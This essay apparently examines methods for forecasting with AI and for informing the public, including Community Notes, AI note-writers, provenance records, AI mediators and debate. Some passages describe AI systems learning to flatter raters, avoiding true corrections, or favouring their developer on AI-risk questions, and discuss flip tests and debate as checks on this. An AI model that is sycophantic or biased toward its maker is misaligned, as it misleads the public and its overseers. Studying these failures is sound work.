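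People have also underestimated AI's practical importance. Forecasters predicted about half of actual AI revenue, which reflects how much customers will pay to use AI. The same people gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of chemical, biological and nuclear risk from medium to high in 2025, which it did. That rating was the company's judgement about its models, whereas the laboratory trial measured what novices achieved with the models of that summer. Both concern AI's practical effect, but a forecaster can underestimate the risk rating and still overestimate what novices will achieve.

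The record also provides less evidence than it appears to. Some of the questions overlap, as MATH appears in both Steinhardt's experiment and the tournament. By the formula for correlated forecasters, four questions with a correlation of 0.5 provide only as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones. People also retell the olympiad forecast and the two trials because the results were surprising. Planners would therefore do better to prepare for a wider range of outcomes in both directions than to assume that AI will always progress faster, or always be less useful, than experts say.

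### Questions that resolve too late

Forecasters' near-term accuracy has so far been a poor guide to whose long-range views to trust. In the 2022 tournament, people's accuracy on the 38 resolved questions was almost uncorrelated with their estimates of the risks to humanity by 2100. That could mean skill at forecasting three years ahead doesn't carry over to longer periods, or that few of the 38 questions had much to do with the later risks.

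The next batch of questions resolves in 2030, and even a relevant one may settle little. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. If he has, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he hasn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91, which is almost no evidence.

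Some forecasts may be too imprecise to ever resolve cleanly. On the institute's panel, 58% of experts expected AI to make people in the US better at difficult decisions over the next 20 years, compared with 37% of the public. More precise questions can also take years to resolve. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, commissioned forecasts of AI progress in 2019. By June 2023, 69 of the 111 questions had resolved unambiguously, according to *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023).

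*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to questions about existential risk, because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies are hard to find. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* recommends scoring more forecasts of events six to 24 months away, which provides faster feedback. These forecasts help with questions about the more distant future only if people choose events relevant to those questions.

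Conditional questions can help identify those milestones. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to estimate the risk of an outbreak if a future laboratory trial found success rates of 25% with AI and 5% without it. The median estimate rose from 0.3% to 0.7%, so such a trial would be worth running. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) also reports its panel's forecasts of harms under different speeds of AI progress.

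Answers to conditional questions must also fit together. Someone who gives that trial result a 10% chance, and puts the risk at 0.7% if it happens and 0.25% if it doesn't, should put the overall risk at

0.1 × 0.7% + 0.9 × 0.25% ≈ 0.3%.

A forecaster who says 1% has contradicted herself, and anyone can show this without waiting until 2028. But a forecaster can pass this test and still be wrong, because it detects only inconsistency.

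Reciprocal scoring judges forecasts against other people's judgement when there is no outcome to score them against. Each forecaster tries to predict the median answer of a separate group of skilled forecasters, and her penalty is the squared difference between her answer and that median. If that group is well informed and she can't communicate with its members, her best strategy is often to work out the truth and expect them to do the same.

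Reciprocal scoring can give a better score to the worse forecast if the whole comparison group makes the same mistake, as the olympiad question illustrates. Suppose that in 2022 one forecaster had said 2% and another 30%, and that the comparison group's median was the superforecasters' 2.3%. The first forecaster's penalty would have been almost zero and the second's 0.08. Once AI had won gold, the second would have had the better Brier score, 0.49 compared with 0.96.

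Predictions of other people's answers are also easy to misread. The panel's first survey asked what share of panelists would, in 2030, choose each of several scenarios as the best description of AI's progress. Someone who expects 30% of them to choose the rapid-progress scenario may think that scenario very likely or very unlikely. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented these shares as probabilities, and the institute corrected the wording after readers objected.

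Researchers could test reciprocal scoring on questions that resolve within two years by checking whether the people it ranks highest also earn the best Brier scores. Even a good result would leave some doubt about forecasts for 2050, because a group's shared mistakes may grow over longer periods.

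## Methods for forecasting teams and public institutions

Forecasting teams and public bodies already use AI, so they have to choose safeguards before researchers have properly tested most of them. The table sorts the main methods by the best evidence so far for each. Field evidence comes from live tournaments or ordinary users and doesn't always show that a method works well.

| Method | Problem it addresses | Best evidence |
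|---|---|---|
| Weights based on past results | Trusting the wrong forecaster | Field for people, old questions for people with AI |
| Crowd-written notes | Misleading posts without context | Field |
| AI-written notes that people rate | Too few notes, too late | Field |
| Signed provenance records | Faked or altered images | Experiments |
| AI mediators | Loud members dominating a group | Experiments |
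| Debate between AI advisers | One persuasive but mistaken adviser | Experiments |
| Investigating large disagreements | Averaging in an avoidable mistake | Proposal |
| AI-free check forecasts | Hidden loss of skill, shared errors | Proposal |
| Tests for favouring the developer | Advice that serves the AI's maker | Proposal |

### One question, step by step

Suppose a charity that depends on a government grant asks a forecasting team whether parliament will pass next year's budget by 31 December. The team has several human forecasters and two AI systems. All numbers in this example are invented.

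| Step | On the budget question | Evidence for the step |
|---|---|---|
| Define the question | A temporary spending law doesn't count as a budget | Standard practice in scored tournaments |
| People and AI forecast separately | People's median is 40%, the AI systems' average is 65% | Tests on models, none on a mixed team |
| Combine the forecasts using past results | 47.5% | Almost 5,000 old questions, but an inconclusive check on later ones |
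| Investigate gaps of more than 15 points | The AI systems had counted a temporary law; the corrected forecast is 41.5% | None |
| Keep some forecasts free of AI | On one question in five, some members work without it | None |

On the team's 200 resolved questions, the best weight for the AI systems was 0.3, so the combined forecast is 0.40 + 0.3 × (0.65 − 0.40) = 0.475, or 47.5%. After the team restates the rules, the AI systems' average falls to 45%, and the same formula gives 41.5%.

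A developer may replace its model every few months, and the weight a team gave the old model's forecasts may not suit the new one. The team can't reliably test the new model on old questions, because its training data may include the answers. Forethought suggests training models only on text written before a fixed date, so that researchers could test forecasting methods on later events whose outcomes are already known. Until such models exist, a team should probably lower the weight after a major change and let it rise again as questions resolve.

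Large disagreements between forecasts deserve the most attention because the possible loss grows with the square of the gap. If one of two forecasts is exactly right, using the other worsens the expected Brier score by 0.0025 when they differ by 5 percentage points, and by 0.0625 when they differ by 25. *Telling the Future* lists faults worth looking for in AI forecasts, such as web pages the system couldn't read, probabilities it combined wrongly and connections it missed, though people make some of these mistakes too.

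An investigation can easily make a forecast worse. Team members may look for errors only in the AI's reasoning, or search until they find support for their own view, as participants did when they searched the web to check GPT-4's answers. It would help to have someone who made no forecast examine both the team's reasoning and the AI's. The team should save and score the forecasts from before and after each investigation. If the revised forecasts are no better after 100 investigations, the team should stop making them. It should also investigate a few questions on which everyone agreed, since people and AI may have made the same mistake.

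### Forecasts without AI

Even when people and AI forecast separately, the human forecasts aren't independent of AI, because most forecasters now use AI for research. A team can run an AI-free check, in which randomly chosen members forecast randomly chosen questions without chatbots, AI summaries or other people's forecasts. The team can still give its client the combined forecast, so the main drawback is the extra work.

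A team can measure how much AI adds by comparing members' unaided forecasts with the team's usual AI-assisted forecasts on the same questions. To see whether members' unaided skill is declining, the team can compare the accuracy of their unaided forecasts each year with that of a simple rule, such as predicting the base rate. A growing gap between assisted and unaided forecasts isn't enough to show a decline, because it could just mean that the AI has improved.

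A small team will learn slowly from comparing its AI-assisted and AI-free forecasts. If the difference between the two Brier scores on a question has a standard deviation of 0.15, the team would need about 440 questions for an 80% chance of detecting an average difference of 0.02, or about 70 for a difference of 0.05. It might notice a warning sign before any question resolves if the two sets of forecasts consistently differ, for example if members always give AI accidents a lower probability after using AI.

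The checks fail if people cheat, as some programmers did in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, so the team may have to supervise the work. Even with supervision, forecasters will read articles whose authors used AI.

### Current practice

Few organisations publish enough detail to show whether they follow anything like this protocol. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, publishes a good deal. Its *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) puts forecasts from experts and Metaculus users beside those from three AI companies, Mantic, Preseen and FutureSearch. Readers can search the AI systems' explanations. Resolved and cancelled questions stay on the page, so bad forecasts remain visible.

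The explanations help readers investigate disagreements by letting them check whether an AI system has its facts right, but they don't necessarily show how the system arrived at its number. The forecasts are hard to rank by accuracy. Mantic produced its forecasts on 16 June, the expert survey closed on 27 July, and the Metaculus figures are from 11 August, so some forecasters had up to eight weeks more news than others. The experts also answered only six of the questions. Bright Line Watch gives their forecasts both as stated and after a correction for pessimism, so readers can see how much the correction matters.

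According to Telling the Future, an AI system can do research and analysis in half an hour that would take the paper's author a week. This makes it practical to forecast dozens of smaller questions about a single decision.

### Getting decision-makers to use forecasts

Decision-makers often ignore forecasts, sometimes for good reasons. A forecast may answer a slightly different question from the one they face. A public record of forecasts can also embarrass senior people.

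It helps to work out first what probability would change the decision. Suppose the charity is deciding whether to hire staff now. If it waits and the budget passes, the delay costs £20,000. If it hires and the budget fails, it loses £30,000. It should therefore hire only if the chance of the budget passing is above 60%. The AI systems' original forecast of 65% would have meant hiring, whereas 47.5% and 41.5% both mean waiting. A team that knows the threshold in advance can also see that it needn't spend another day deciding between 41.5% and 47.5%.

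The charity may have better options than hiring or waiting, such as a short contract or a loan, and forecasting what parliament will do won't help it think of them. Harford argues that the process of forecasting is valuable in itself, because a good scenario exercise makes experts and decision-makers think through the possibilities together. He cites research by Mellers, Tetlock and Hal Arkes in which taking part in forecasting tournaments tended to reduce political polarisation.

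The Forecasting Research Institute's conditional trees method involves people earlier. Experts name events that would change their estimate of some distant outcome, then work out which of those events would be most informative. A client could do this with an AI system after writing down what would change her own mind. This seems promising, but a good test would have to measure her decisions as well as her satisfaction.

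### The ranking rule behind Community Notes

Institutions that inform the public need methods that millions of people will accept, including people who distrust one another. In Community Notes, volunteers propose short corrections to posts on X, others rate them, and an algorithm selects which ones everyone sees. To address this need, the algorithm requires agreement between raters who usually disagree.

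A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, give the algorithm's model of a rating:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ.

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, iᵤ is how generous the rater is, and iₙ is how helpful the note is. The last term is the rater's viewpoint fᵤ multiplied by the note's slant fₙ, so it is positive when the two match. The algorithm estimates these values from the ratings. It doesn't use information about anyone's politics, but the viewpoints it finds correspond closely to left and right. Under the basic rule, a note is displayed if iₙ is above 0.4 and fₙ is between −0.5 and 0.5.

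In the following invented example, 80% of raters lean right. Right-leaning raters have a viewpoint of +0.5 and left-leaning raters −0.5, μ is 0.2, and no rater is unusually generous.

| Note | Average rating, left | Average rating, right | Average of all ratings | Helpfulness iₙ | Slant fₙ | Displayed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0 | Yes |
| B | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.82 | 0.35 | 0.9 | No |

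Note B would win a simple vote, but its support comes almost entirely from one side. The real algorithm also pulls its estimates towards zero when a note has few ratings, so a good note may stay hidden.

The rule measures agreement rather than accuracy, so it can fail when both sides share a false belief or when one side rejects a true correction. There is some evidence that displayed notes are accurate on at least one subject. Allen and others studied notes about COVID-19 vaccines and found that 97% were entirely accurate.

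Truong and colleagues ran X's published code on simulated notes and raters to find out how often the rule fails. They counted a note as deserving display if its true helpfulness and slant met the rule's own thresholds. When every rater rated every note and nobody was polarised, the rule hid only 1.3% of deserving notes. With as few ratings per note as on the real platform, it hid more than 40% of them in every condition tried. When the notes themselves were highly polarised, almost 80% of those displayed didn't deserve it, though by this definition many of them would be slanted and not necessarily false.

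A minority of hostile raters could also block every good note. In simulations, this happened when about 12% of raters consistently marked good notes down. X removes raters who often disagree with the final verdict, but above that share the hostile raters began to determine the verdict. Real saboteurs would probably find this harder, because the simulated ones recognised every good note and did nothing else that might expose them.

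### Effects on the spread of posts

Community Notes slow the spread of misleading posts, but they often arrive late. *Community Notes Moderate Engagement With and Diffusion of False Information Online* (Slaughter, Peytavin and colleagues, 2025) estimates that reposts fall by 46.1% after a note appears, but by only 11.6% over a post's whole life. Dividing the second figure by the first suggests that about a quarter of reposts would have come after the note. If notes appeared before half of the reposts, the total reduction would roughly double to 23%.

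*Did the Roll-Out of Community Notes Reduce Engagement With Misinformation on X/Twitter?* found no significant fall in engagement with misleading posts when X introduced the notes, and suggests that the notes appeared too slowly to affect the early, most viral stage of a post's spread. This is compatible with the other result, because a modest effect on the few posts that receive a displayed note would be hard to detect in total engagement with misleading posts. Notes may also shame authors into deleting their posts. The University of Rochester reports that authors were 32% more likely to delete posts with public notes than posts with private notes.

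### Notes written by AI

AI could write more notes and write them sooner. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposed that both people and AI write notes but only people rate them. X adopted this arrangement in September 2025.

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) describes the rules for AI writers on Community Notes. Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who wrote the paper, work on the system at SpaceXAI, the company behind X and Grok. A new AI writer first submits 50 practice notes. At least 95% must have working links, at least 98% must pass a check for abuse, and enough must resemble notes that people have found helpful. After that, the writer's daily quota depends on its "hit rate", which is the number of its notes displayed minus the number judged unhelpful, divided by all its notes with enough ratings. A writer with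 a hit rate of 10% can submit 50 notes a day, and one with 20% can submit 500.

Since the launch, AI writers have helped raise the number of notes displayed each day by 86%. In June 2026, SpaceXAI's own system wrote 41% of proposed notes and 52% of displayed ones, while using only 22% of the ratings. It saves ratings partly by deleting its notes when early ratings suggest they will fail.

Two outside studies seem to disagree about how well AI notes do.

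| Share of notes displayed | AI | People |
|---|---|---|
| All notes, September 2025 to March 2026 (R Street) | 18.0% | 8.9% |
| Notes on the same posts, November 2025 to January 2026 (Li and Bakker) | 13.1% | 18.0% |

The first row comes from R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, which covers 24 AI writers. They could write only about posts that users had already flagged as misleading, whereas people can write about any post, including ones that few raters will see. Much of the AI writers' lead therefore probably comes from which posts they wrote about.

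The second row comes from *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026), which tested a single AI writer that the researchers built themselves. The AI had to wait for users to flag a post, so on posts with both AI and human notes, two thirds of the human notes came first and collected more ratings. Among people who had rated every note on a post, the AI notes scored slightly higher for helpfulness (0.21 against 0.18). Left-leaning, neutral and right-leaning raters all rated the AI notes higher than the human notes.

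Raters preferred the AI notes mainly for their sources and neutral language. Among people who criticised a note, a similar share called it incorrect whether AI (24.0%) or a person (22.6%) had written it. They were more likely to call the AI notes unnecessary, often because the AI had corrected a joke. Neither Li and Bakker nor Miller and colleagues had experts check whether the AI notes were true, so these results show that people accept AI notes but not that the notes are more accurate than human ones.

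That gap in the evidence matters because SpaceXAI trained one of its writing models on what people had previously found helpful, and chatbots learn to flatter through the same kind of training. Requiring approval from raters with opposing views is a better safeguard than requiring it from one user, but the model could still learn to sound balanced or to avoid true corrections that one side dislikes.

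Control over the notes has also become concentrated. Indicator found that eight AI contributors wrote 50.3% of visible notes in the first three weeks of May 2026. Even Li and Bakker's independent writer used Grok to search for evidence. Several writers could therefore repeat the same mistake if they rely on the same model.

AI writers may also discourage human ones. In June 2026, 42% of posts with a displayed note had no note proposed by a person. Miller and colleagues take this as a sign that people were satisfied with the AI notes, but some may have given up because AI had already written one. R Street found that people still wrote between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month up to March 2026, so there was no obvious collapse by then. X has also tried a closer collaboration, in which AI drafts a note on a flagged post and people rate the draft. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community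 Notes* (2026) examines this approach.

### Provenance records

An image can carry a provenance record from the start, whereas a note helps after a misleading post has begun to spread. Under C2PA, a technical standard that Adobe, Microsoft and the BBC helped found, a camera or editing program attaches a signed record of how the file was made and edited. A reader's software can then detect whether the file or the record has changed since signing.

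A provenance record disappears if someone takes a screenshot or a website strips it out, so its absence proves little. A valid signature doesn't prove that a scene was real either, since anyone can photograph a fake image on a screen. Feng and colleagues (2023) tested such records on 595 people in *Examining the Impact of Provenance-Enabled Media on Trust and Accuracy Perceptions*. The records often made people doubt deceptive images, especially composites, but incomplete or invalid records sometimes made them disbelieve honest ones. Such mistakes could be common until most cameras and websites preserve the records.

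Written claims don't carry a signature showing where they came from, as a photo can when the camera signs it. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2025) proposes that AI break a document into separate claims and trace each one's citations back to the original data. The tool would rate the reliability of each link and flag circular citations, in which sources support only one another. This would be especially useful when AI systems have copied an error from one page to the next. But many writers don't cite their sources, so the tool would have to guess where some claims came from, and readers might not be able to tell when it guessed wrong.

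### AI mediators and debaters

Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, is designed to help groups find common ground. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. A language model drafts several group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The members then criticise the top-ranked draft, and the system revises it.

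In trials with 5,734 people in total, participants chose the AI's statements over those of human mediators 56% of the time. Their views also tended to move closer together, and the results held in a virtual citizens' assembly of people representative of the UK population. The human mediators were other participants, so professional mediators might have done better. As with Community Notes, the main risk is that a statement can win everyone's support by being vague or by repeating a shared mistake. The trials didn't test whether people's factual beliefs became more accurate.

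In an AI debate, two systems argue for opposite answers before a human judge who knows less than they do. Each is meant to expose the other's errors. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan et al., 2024) tested this method on questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% when they had neither the story nor a debate.

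Those debaters could quote the story, and software confirmed that the quotations were genuine. A debate about whether a government will fall has no such text to quote. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton and colleagues (2024) used AI judges and found that debate clearly helped when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, but had mixed results on other tasks. Reading arguments for both answers did not significantly help Recchia and colleagues' participants. Two copies of one model may also share a false belief that neither will challenge. A forecasting team could test debate on its large disagreements with little effort by recording the judge's probability before and after.

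### Proposals and pilots

Forethought describes three other tools for public use. Current AI could run at least a basic version of each, but no trial has tested whether any of them makes people's beliefs more accurate.

| Design | How it would work | Main way it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Community notes for everything | AI adds context anywhere on the internet when it predicts that most readers will find it helpful | Notes appear before readers have judged them |
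| Rhetoric highlighting | AI marks misleading arguments and misused citations as people read | Too many warnings, or biased ones |
| Reliability tracking | AI checks a public figure's past claims, forecasts and promises | Lawsuits, and speakers who turn vague to protect their scores |

Forethought estimates that an AI-written note on a short post would cost 1 to 10 cents, which is cheap if thousands of people read it. Having AI highlight an hour's worth of reading might take three million tokens (the word fragments that AI companies charge for) and cost from one dollar to hundreds of dollars. Newspapers and government offices could afford this for important documents long before ordinary readers could afford it for everything they read.

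The checker's mistakes would also distort reliability scores. Suppose an AI misjudges one in ten true claims and one in ten false claims. Someone whose claims are 95% true would appear to be right 86% of the time, and someone whose claims are 60% true would appear to be right 58% of the time. Random mistakes of this kind shrink the differences between people's scores but don't change their ranking. A checker that judged one party more harshly could reverse the ranking, so its designers would need to measure its errors separately for each party.

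The Future of Life Foundation has funded early work on such tools. Its *AI for Human Reasoning Fellowship* offered people $25,000 to $50,000 each to spend 12 weeks in 2025 developing pilot projects, with advice from experts. In Elicit's *Will We Get Wise Enough Fast Enough?*, the head of a company that makes AI research tools describes a mediation project in which an AI talks to each member of a group separately and passes relevant information between them. He also thinks getting people to adopt such tools may matter more than building them. A 12-week pilot can show that a tool runs and that some people like it, but a controlled trial is needed to show that it improves their judgement.

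### Whether people can trust the helper

All the methods that use AI depend on a company that may have an interest in the answer, most obviously when the subject is AI itself. A developer could train its model to play down the risks of AI or the case for regulation. It could also do this unintentionally, if its staff gave higher ratings to answers they found reasonable.

Forethought proposes "flip tests", which change only the name of the organisation in a scenario. For example, a tester could describe the same safety failure at two AI companies and ask each company's model to rate how serious it is, with higher numbers meaning more serious.

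| | Failure at company A | Failure at company B |
|---|---|---|
| A's model | 5.8 | 6.5 |
| B's model | 6.6 | 6.0 |

Each model rated its own maker's failure as less serious. If both had rated A's failure as less serious, the ratings might have reflected a better safety record at A, but this pattern is much harder to explain without bias. Elicit suggests publishing such results, partly because a company would not want its model's bias made public.

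Flip tests can't detect a bias that the whole industry shares. If every model underestimates the risks of AI, swapping the companies' names won't reveal it. A team could look for such a bias by scoring a model's forecasts about AI separately from its other forecasts, and by comparing them with forecasts people made without AI. If the model's forecasts of AI accidents or new regulation were consistently too low while its other forecasts were well calibrated, the team would have good reason to give it less weight on such questions. The team still couldn't score forecasts about the distant future, where a bias could do the most harm, because the outcomes aren't known yet.

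Evaluating these tools will also become harder as AI does more of the work of building them. Forethought points out that human judgement then becomes a disproportionately expensive part of development. Suppose people can review 100 changes to a tool each month, and AI makes 10,000. A random sample of 100 has a 99% chance of including a flaw that affects one change in 20, but only about a 10% chance of including one that affects one in 1,000. AI could review the rest, but someone would then have to show that the reviewing AI didn't share the flaw.

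Forethought uses the term "trust lock-in" for people staying with a flawed early tool. A popular tool could become more entrenched by recommending itself over its rivals. Automation adds to the danger because building a good fact-checker now takes editorial judgement, which responsible organisations tend to have more of, but later it may mostly take computing power, which anyone with enough money can buy.

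| Remedy | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Outside tests | Find bias that a company has missed or hidden | Companies can train for a known test or change the model afterwards |
| Published records | Show how past forecasts and fact-checks turned out | They say little about unfamiliar or distant questions |
| Several suppliers | Reveal mistakes that only one system makes | Systems with similar training can share the others |

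Forethought suggests that organisations with smaller budgets but better incentives than AI companies concentrate on evaluating the companies' tools publicly, because evaluating tools may cost less than building them. These evaluators should keep some test questions secret, vary their methods and repeat the tests on the version people actually use. They also need access to a system's internal processes and records to settle disputes about why it gave an answer.

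Buying forecasts from several suppliers works best if the buyer measures how independent those forecasts are. A ministry could give three AI systems the same resolved questions and check whether they make the same avoidable mistakes. If they do, a fourth system will add little, and the ministry would learn more by paying for some forecasts made without AI.
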